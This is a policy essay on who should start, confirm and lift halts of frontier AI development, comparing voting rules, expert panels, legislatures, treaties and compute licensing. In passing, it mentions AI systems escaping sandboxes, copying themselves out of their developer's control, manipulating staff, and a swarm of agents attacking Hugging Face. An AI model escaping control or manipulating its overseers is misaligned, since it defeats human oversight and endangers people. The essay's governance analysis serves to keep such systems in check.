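| Half the time, all three simply adopt the verdict of one shared report | 83.7% / 18.6% | 74.2% / 6.4% | 52.2% / 5.1% |
| Those who disagree with the first speaker give way half the time | 87.3% / 18.8% | 72.1% / 8.2% | 50.6% / 3.0% |
| Each official who favours a halt keeps quiet half the time | 72.5% / 14.3% | 28.2% / 0.7% | 4.3% / under 0.1% |

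The three rules give more similar results when the officials rely on the same information. If they always followed one report that was as accurate as a single official, every rule would give 70% and 10%, and the second and third signatures would add nothing. Deferring to the first speaker has a similar effect. In both cases, unanimity looks safer than it is, because three signatures may represent little more than one opinion.

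Reluctance to speak up does the most damage. When people are reluctant, the two-of-three rule, which looked best at a ratio of 9, misses more than 70% of real dangers. The any-one rule still catches most of them because only one person has to speak up.

Officials should talk to each other, since one may know something the others don't. A sensible procedure is for each to write down a verdict and reasons before the meeting, then discuss the case and vote again. It helps if one official relies on an outside tester and another on the developer's logs. The officials also need a rule for what happens if they still disagree after the discussion.

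### Does the unilateralist's curse apply to stopping?

When many people can each take a step that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about it decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and illustrate it with the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits into the countryside in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two and reportedly said that they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

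In the model, each person estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, one person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With five people, at least one would do so about 58% of the time, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to stopping. Bostrom and colleagues show that the mathematics is the same, with the sign reversed, when one person can spoil a plan that needs everybody. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Letting anyone stop the launch is the same as requiring everyone to agree to it. If any one of many officials can halt frontier AI, the most worried official decides and there will be too many halts,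 whereas requiring all of them to agree leaves the decision to the least worried official and will lead to too few.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to developers. If five companies can each release a dangerous capability, the least worried company decides whether it is released. Letting one official order a halt may therefore correct an existing tendency towards too many releases.

Mistaken halts are usually easier to undo than mistaken releases. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible steps, but they list some remaining costs: people waste resources undoing mistakes, harm may occur before anyone notices, and opponents may keep reversing each other's decisions. A long halt can also do permanent damage, as when drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

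This is a good argument for letting one person order a short halt but not a long one. Suppose any one of the three officials can start a short halt, and two must agree to extend it. About 238 of the 1,000 alarms would then lead to a short halt that only one official supports. If each does a twentieth as much harm as a needless full halt, together they do about as much harm as 12 needless full halts. At a harm ratio of 9, the short halts are worthwhile if the extra time persuades a second official in about 7% of the cases where the danger is real, provided it doesn't also lead to more needless long halts. More than one person should have to approve steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require "two keys" for decisions of that kind.

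Two essays dispute how serious the curse is. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it depends on people failing to take into account that others could also act. Someone who can act alone should ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and decided not to act. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss this remedy, and calculate that the evidence each person should require rises quickly with the number of people who could act. But the calculation assumes that everyone knows roughly how many others there are and how they will reason, and an engineer who sees an alarming log may not know this.

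*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that acting without general consent has mostly been beneficial. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to hold back. Frances Kelsey, for example, was right to hold out against approving thalidomide. A few famous successes can't show how often lone objectors are wrong, but the riders at Davis station suggest that people with the power to stop something may be too reluctant to use it. Telling them to be more cautious about using it would increase that reluctance.

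### Misuse, capture and delay

These calculations all assume that officials want the right answer. A single official might instead use the power for political ends, as some observers suspected in June, or to help a favoured company. Giving three people the power to act alone increases this risk, because an interested party has to win over only one of them.

If all three officials must agree, any one of them can block a halt. A developer that wants to avoid halts then needs the loyalty of just one official, perhaps one who hopes to work for it later. If one official always opposes halts, none ever happens under unanimity, but 49% of warranted halts still happen under the two-of-three rule, which then requires the other two to agree. If one official instead always wants to halt, the any-one rule halts everything, while the two-of-three rule orders 91% of warranted halts and 19% of needless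 ones. Only under the two-of-three rule is a halt still more likely for a real danger than for a false alarm in both cases.

Officials can also fail to act even when no one has bribed or pressured them. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concern about the bank for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They want fixed terms, a review of decisions not to act, and a waiting period before the supervisor's staff can work for a laboratory.

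Agreement also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a chain of approvals is slower than a committee whose members all consider a case at the same time. If three officials each need a day, the committee decides after one day and the chain after three. The alert in OpenAI's replay of the July break-in would have given them a little more than 30 hours, enough for the committee but not the chain. Either arrangement would also need a deputy for each official, or a rule that counts silence as agreement to a short halt, because otherwise an official could block a halt by not answering the phone.

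### A design that splits the decision

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its control. Any member of the project's staff can start a halt, but continuing the halt takes more senior people.

| Stage | Who decides or acts | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Any staff member who suspects an extreme and imminent risk | A duty officer carries out the instruction to stop the training run |
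| Within about an hour | The internal compliance and risk-monitoring teams | Those who asked for the halt submit a report justifying it |
| Several hours later, if the threat seems credible | The project's board and a senior official of the executive branch | The case goes up to them |
| Extend or resume | The board | To resume, the technical teams must show that doing so is safe, and a supermajority must agree |

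Junior staff would get this power because they work directly with the model and may see the danger first. The duty officer would be the only intermediary, so junior staff wouldn't need permission from a series of managers. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

The president could also order an immediate halt alone, for reasons that engineers may not know about, such as a crisis with a rival state. This order would also go through the duty officer, because the data centres would have no outside connection and so could not be shut down remotely.

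Other industries already let junior people stop dangerous work. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that halts it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues add that nobody may punish the worker for it. Airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains, because failing to speak up has often contributed to accidents. The law gives AI staff less help. The US Supreme Court held in 1980 that workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a right would cover only a person's own duties, not a halt to the whole project.

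The obvious objection to letting any employee order a halt is that a foreign agent, or an employee opposed to the project, could stop a training run whenever they liked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests instead that staff only request a halt, and that the compliance or risk-monitoring team must answer quickly. Whether that is fast enough depends on how suddenly a model could become dangerous, which nobody knows. The paper treats immediate power for all staff as the more cautious choice and relies on senior sign-off after an hour to limit abuse.

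The one-hour limit also makes honest mistakes much less disruptive. If a project had 500 staff, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of needlessly stopping the run in any week, there would be a needless halt about every two weeks. One-hour halts would take up about 0.3% of the project's time, while two-week halts would leave the run idle about half the time. A saboteur could still order one short halt after another, so the rules should require a second person to back any repeat halt based on the same evidence.

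A duty officer who is unreachable, or who argues instead of acting, could defeat the arrangement, so it would be safer to have two on duty and let either carry out the instruction. The design would also be harder to use in a private company, where managers worry about rivals and staff may worry about their shares. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is a narrower version of this design.

### Who must agree to resume?

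A restart needs its own rule about who must agree. Perez found that none of the seven binding stop requirements he surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume. He describes the return of Anthropic's models in June as staged and conditioned on evidence, which is better than an all-or-nothing restart. But Lutnick controlled both the start and the end of that halt, which gave him more to bargain with than an official who can start a halt but not end it.

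Suppose a board of five decides whether to restart, and each member would independently approve 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones.

| Votes needed to resume | Safe models restarted | Dangerous models restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99.1% | 16.3% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| All five | 59.0% | 0.2% |

Requiring four votes instead of three to lift a halt keeps about 7% more of the safe models halted, but it cuts dangerous restarts by four-fifths. That seems worthwhile when a dangerous restart could do irreversible harm. The four-vote rule also lets two members keep a halt in place against the wishes of the other three, so the developer has to worry about capture as well.

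The burden of proof matters as much as the number of votes. A halt could continue only if someone shows that the model is dangerous, or it could continue until the developer shows that the model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the burden on the project's technical teams, who must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is below a level the board has set. If they can't, the project doesn't go ahead, even if the only reason is that the science is too immature. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

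Applied strictly, this would let one worried employee stop a run on a suspicion and then require the project to produce a proof that nobody knows how to give, so a one-hour halt could last for years. The design reduces this risk by letting lower levels resolve concerns before they reach the board. A clearer solution would be to shift the burden of proof as the halt gets longer. During the first days, those who want to continue the halt would have to show a credible danger, and the halt would lapse if they failed. Once a majority of the board had found such a danger, the developer would have to show that it had dealt with the problem.

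The standard for restarting should also depend on which activity restarts. A board might forbid a halted model's release but let researchers run it on isolated computers, since they may need to study it to write the safety case. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a fast appeal and publish every override with a name and a reason. This would make it harder for a board to give in quietly or hold out without good reason.

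### What a drill would test

The US government's CRITIC system, set up in 1959, sends the president and other senior officials intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similar drills for dangerous AI capabilities.

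A useful drill might start with a junior employee finding a worrying log at three in the morning. Observers would time how long the employee takes to reach the duty officer, and would check that the training run has really stopped. They could make one official unreachable to see whether a deputy steps in. They could then give the board a safety case with a planted flaw, to test whether it approves a restart too easily.

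Drills could also replace some of the invented numbers. Organisers could give each official a set of mock cases, some dangerous and some harmless, and record every verdict before and after discussion. The first verdicts would show how accurate the officials are and whether they make the same mistakes, and the later changes would show how much they influence one another. The estimates would be rough. If an official caught 14 of 20 mock dangers, the measured rate would be 70%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Officials who know they are in a drill would also probably order halts more readily than in a real emergency, because they risk nothing by doing so.

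## Should expert panels, legislatures or international bodies make the call?

Companies and one government department were responsible for the halts of 2026, but a law or treaty could give the decision to scientists, legislators or a group of states. Whichever body decides needs to be able to act quickly and to see and understand the evidence. The people affected also have to accept its right to decide, and the body should be hard for companies and governments to capture.

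### Should experts advise or decide?

When an outbreak may be an international emergency, the Director-General of the World Health Organization asks a committee of outside experts for advice, then decides himself whether to declare one. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway and gave his reasons publicly. His emergency recommendations lapse after three months unless he renews them, and governments don't have to follow them.

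The same split makes sense for AI. An expert panel can estimate the probability of danger better than a minister can. But the threshold for acting also depends on how much harm a needless halt would do, and a computer scientist has no special authority to weigh a hospital's lost software against a possible cyberattack. A named official can also answer for the decision afterwards, which is harder for a committee.

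The drawback is that officials can ignore advice, as the European Commission can with alerts from the EU's scientific panel. Requiring officials to reply to the panel in writing within a few days would at least make it clear when they ignore it.

Advisers also depend on others for their evidence. The WHO relies largely on governments to report outbreaks, and they may have reasons to delay. The UN's scientific panel on AI is similarly dependent. It can assess research and publish warnings, but it can't demand a company's logs or order anyone to stop. As of December 2026 it gives governments that distrust one another a shared source of advice, but it took ten weeks to report on the Hugging Face breach, so it is probably too slow to warn of an emergency.

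### Who picks the panel?

Experts disagree about AI far more than they do about most diseases. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. But Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, and others estimated in 2025 that laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

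Part of this gap exists because the two groups answered different questions. The institute reported a median and used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo's group described how early a danger could come, and a system might be dangerous long before it met the institute's definition. Even so, an official who asked both groups how much time was left would get very different advice.

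Whoever appoints an expert panel has a lot of influence over its verdict. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Jensen Huang of Nvidia considers the risks overblown. A panel of people who share Hubinger's view and a panel of people who share Huang's could read the same test result and, in good faith, recommend opposite things.

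A government can limit this problem by appointing the panel before any alarm, for fixed terms, and by including people with different starting views. It can also ask the panel a narrower question, because experts who disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence will arrive may still agree on whether a particular model broke out of its sandbox. Each member should state a probability before and after seeing the evidence, so that the official can tell how much of the verdict comes from the evidence rather than from prior beliefs.

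### Evaluators inside the companies

Experts see much more when they work inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The team would examine both the training process and the finished models, and report incidents. Amodei said the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own stated practices, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

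He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Coordination with authoritarian governments would be the last and hardest step. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe and the evaluators would confirm that they had, in effect a shared checkpoint between generations of models.

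His November essay sets the checkpoint at 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During that time, a company that had finished a much more capable model would not use it to improve the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

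A scheduled checkpoint suits an expert body because nobody has to declare an emergency to get time for an examination. But the time has to be long enough. METR needed 11 weeks to study how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which would fit within 90 days but not 60 or 14.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what was removed.

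Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will get less access. The company is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic does not share its model architecture, partly because evaluators may also work for its rivals. METR keeps the team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

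OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators, but Musk's support was more limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would leave the most capable models running inside the laboratories.

The evaluators' independence is still in doubt. The companies choose who reviews them, and Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. thezvi praises the original commitment but thinks it has not entirely survived, because protecting trade secrets conflicted with giving full access. The evaluators are competent and have good access to evidence, but they have no power to stop anything and little legitimacy, since nobody outside the industry appointed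 them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry. He shares Amodei's worry about commercial incentives, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Whatever its motives, a leader gains if everyone slows down together. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be wrong.

### The auditor in the White House accord

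Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that any problems are fixed.

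*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, with no new legal requirements. The agreement does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

An auditor who found a serious danger would therefore tell the board of the company that built the model. The board committee might well order a halt, and its members could insist on one more easily than a junior engineer could. But they owe duties to shareholders, and the accord doesn't give the government a say if they decide to carry on.

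On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, so an official there who recommended a halt would be arguing against its mission.

### Why a vote makes a poor trigger

An elected legislature has the strongest claim to decide for a country. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced one of the bills to pause advanced development, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

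But legislatures are usually too slow to respond to an alarm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In September he worried that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. If he was right, a bill that took a year to pass would come too late.

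Congress can act fast after a visible disaster. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised military force in broad wording that presidents used for two decades. A disputed test score would not produce that kind of agreement, and after a real AI catastrophe, acting fast might no longer help.

Legislators also have trouble examining secret evidence. Before the 2002 vote on war with Iraq, members of Congress could read a classified intelligence assessment of about 90 pages. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. Even fewer legislators would probably read a technical report on a model's capabilities.

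The drawbacks of having legislatures decide matter little when they set the triggers for a halt beforehand. Legislators can then hold hearings, take advice from rival experts and argue in public about how many needless halts the country should tolerate. That question is about values, and elected representatives are the right people to answer it. They can let a regulator update the numbers that go out of date, as the EU AI Act does by allowing the Commission to change its computing threshold without a full new law.

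### Confirming a halt within a fixed time

A legislature can also review a halt that somebody else has started. In France, the government can declare a state of emergency by itself, but only parliament can extend it beyond twelve days. That deadline forced a quick vote after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, but it didn't make legislators more willing to refuse. Parliament extended the emergency within a week and then five more times, until November 2017.

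Whether a halt continues or lapses if nobody votes matters more than the length of the deadline. Suppose it continues until Congress ends it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by its own vote. It has to pass a measure the president can veto, so a president who wants to keep the halt needs only 34 of the 100 senators to sustain the veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

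If the halt instead lapses unless Congress extends it, there is less risk from an official who abuses the power but more danger if the threat is real. Under the Senate's normal rules, 41 senators can prevent a vote on most bills, so a minority could end the halt by blocking the extension. The law should therefore guarantee a vote by a set date. The president could still veto the extension, so the halt would need either the president's support or two-thirds of both chambers to last.

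The deadline also has to leave time to gather evidence. If Congress voted at the end of the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order, an investigation as thorough as METR's at Anthropic would still be unfinished. Legislators could have the option of a short extension as well as a long one, so that unsure members don't have to choose between ending the halt and extending it for months.

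Companies would lobby hard before such a vote. Capturing a majority of Congress is harder than capturing one official, but under the lapsing rule a company only has to persuade enough members to do nothing.

### MIRI's off switch

A national halt binds only the developers within that country's reach. For the worldwide off switch that MIRI wants, Barnett and Scher suggest the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states as possible authorities, without choosing among them. They also ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow. The June letter to Anthropic answers that question only for finished models.

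Their plan has three stages. In an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, people would first deal with the immediate danger. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that might last decades. The world could skip the first stage if it chose to stop before an emergency.

Each stage probably needs a different decision-maker. A company or national official can cut off a runaway system in minutes, but a treaty body would need longer than that just to contact its members. A moratorium lasting decades would continue after the officials who ordered it had left office, and few people would accept one on the word of a single government.

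MIRI has also drafted an annotated treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that major governments could adopt if they came to see superintelligence as a grave danger. MIRI calls the treaty's numerical limits guesses and expects real negotiators to split its contents among several agreements. It compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left each country to settle the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

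Under treaties like these, governments commit to a halt by joining. They have to agree beforehand that the danger justifies giving up the technology for now, but they don't have to agree about an alarm during a crisis. An off switch requires less agreement at the start, but governments then have to argue about the evidence later, when they have less time.

### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. They are more specific than MIRI about who would do what. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the limit, because better methods let developers build the same capability with less computing. A national regulator or treaty body would set quotas and issue licences. In one version, each advanced chip would do only a licensed amount of calculation, then slow down or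 stop until its owner got a new licence.

If permission to train expires unless renewed, officials who fear blame can stop training by declining to renew it, without having to sign a dramatic order. A deadlocked committee would also stop training, whereas under most other designs its deadlock would let training continue.

The same feature makes the power easier to abuse. Whoever issues licences could favour one company or country without announcing a halt. The plan also wouldn't stop people from using a finished model with the computing power they already have. A related proposal would encrypt new models so nobody could deploy them elsewhere without a key from an oversight body, and several parties might have to release the key together. The original developer could still misuse the model internally.

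### What to do about vetoes

The UN Security Council could order a global halt because its decisions can bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. American and Chinese companies lead the field, so the two governments with the most to lose from a halt could each block it alone. If the Council ordered a halt with no end date, any of the five could later veto a resolution to lift it.

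The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a way around the UN Security Council veto. If one of the main parties complained that Iran was breaking the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no single country could block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

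For AI, a treaty could let any of several states start a short halt that continues unless the Council votes to end it. No state could then veto the start of a halt, but each of those states could use one to interrupt a rival's work, so the halt would need a strict time limit and a ban on repeating it without new evidence. A government that rejects the procedure may also keep training, just as Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran.

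A coalition could avoid the Council and act faster with fewer members, but without China it would leave out the country it most needs to persuade.

### Evidence that a rival will believe

Suppose an American laboratory finds that its new model can escape its controls, and the US government asks China to stop similar work. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the Americans were exaggerating to protect their lead or to gain time after a setback. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning.

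Showing the full evidence might settle the matter, but it could also reveal how to build the model. Anthropic and METR argued over redactions for the same reason, although they trust each other far more than the two governments do.

The governments could instead agree on a test in advance. Each side might write half of the questions and keep them sealed, then watch the test run in the model owner's building and leave with only the score. The owner could still train the model to do well or badly. But a country would have little reason to fake dangerous results if failing meant that its own developers had to stop first.

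Amodei considers stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have checked each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. This precedent is more useful for checking compliance with a halt than for deciding whether to order one. Inspectors can see whether a missile is there, and perhaps whether a large data centre is training a model, but they can't tell by looking whether a model is deceptive.

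Existing arrangements are much more modest. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement described an AI dialogue. On 30 November Amodei still referred to the arrangement as an incident reporting hotline and encouragement for further cooperation. A hotline would help one government warn the other quickly, but it wouldn't help the second government decide whether to believe the warning. The September announcement also did not set up a joint procedure for ordering a halt.

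### Should one country stop first?

A pause by the United States alone makes sense only if its lead is large enough. MIRI adds that the United States could use such a pause as leverage for a global one, but thinks an international pause would probably be safer and more politically viable.

The lead also limits how long a halt by one country is useful. Suppose, with invented dates, that American developers would reach a dangerous capability in six months and Chinese developers in fifteen. An American halt of up to nine months would delay the danger by the full length of the halt. A longer halt would add no further delay, because Chinese developers would reach the capability first.

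The leader's advantage is hard to measure, and it may change once the leader stops. A rival that has been copying the leader's methods may slow down when there is nothing new to copy. thezvi puts more weight on this than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier very far. If he is right, the leader could safely stop for longer than its present lead suggests. But a rival might instead see the halt as its chance to win and put more money into the race.

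A government makes its warning more believable by stopping first, because it would sacrifice a lot if it were bluffing. But stopping first may not give it leverage. The United States could threaten to resume unless China stopped too, but the more dangerous the American model that prompted the halt, the weaker that threat would be, because resuming would endanger Americans as well. It might be better to offer a short halt with a fixed end date, during which the other side can send inspectors and decide whether to join.

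### Does geopolitics rule out a coordinated halt?

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, considers the most reasonable version of an international halt in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Agreed thresholds would trigger the halt, and it would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. He thinks even this would require states to give up an advantage now in the hope, which they can't verify, that their rivals are doing the same. Nuclear inspectors can examine centrifuges, but AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread across the world. Within a year of the United States restricting chip exports to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei.

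Amir would focus on rules that benefit each country whatever the others do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping crisis lines open. A military whose own systems escalate without permission endangers itself first, so it has reason to want human authorisation even if it doesn't trust other countries.

But the same reasoning partly supports a halt. A state that loses control of its own AI is also likely to suffer first, and would want to stop that system even if its rivals carried on. Self-interest no longer gives a state reason to halt when a model is dangerous mainly to other countries, or when the government believes it can manage the risk and win.

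The chip example also proves less than Amir suggests, because it shows only that China could partly get around restrictions it had never accepted, whereas a coordinated halt would be one it had agreed to. Advanced chips still come from a few suppliers, and MIRI considers this concentration the most promising basis for verification while it lasts. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers can now spread training across distant data centres with far less bandwidth between them, which makes a secret run harder to detect.

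Barnett and Scher concede that there is no close historical precedent for a halt. Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they mostly gave up modest short-term benefits, while the expected economic and military benefits of AI are enormous. Amir is probably right that the United States and China could not agree on a halt today, since neither can check on the other. His argument is weaker as a forecast, because inspections and shared tests could make such checks possible, and the two governments could begin work on both without first agreeing that a halt is necessary.

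### Who could start, confirm and lift a halt?

Several of these designs leave at least one of the three powers unassigned. The table's WHO-style panel, legislative confirmation and reversed veto apply existing models to AI, but nobody has adopted them for that purpose.

| Design | Who could start a halt | Who would confirm it | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The company | Nobody, though METR can publish its view | The company |
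| White House accord | The company | Nobody outside it; the auditor reports to a board committee | The company |
| Amodei's proposed law | A regulator; the waiting period starts automatically | Government or licensed testers supply the evidence | The regulator, or the end of the waiting period |
| Expert panel on the WHO model | A named official, after hearing the panel | The same official, at each renewal | The official, or expiry |
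| Legislative confirmation | A named official | The legislature, by a fixed day | The official, or expiry if the legislature doesn't extend it |
| Sanders and Casar bills | Congress, by passing the law | No further vote | A new department, by hiring its staff and issuing the required rules |
| UN Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | No further vote | The Council, with no veto, or expiry |
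| Treaty with a reversed veto | Any of several named states | The Council, by not voting to end it | The Council, or expiry |
| MIRI's off switch | The US government, the Security Council or a coalition | Left open | Left open; the test is justified confidence that work can resume safely |
| Compute Pause Button | A regulator or treaty body, by refusing licences | An expert panel advises on the limit | The same regulator or body, by issuing licences |
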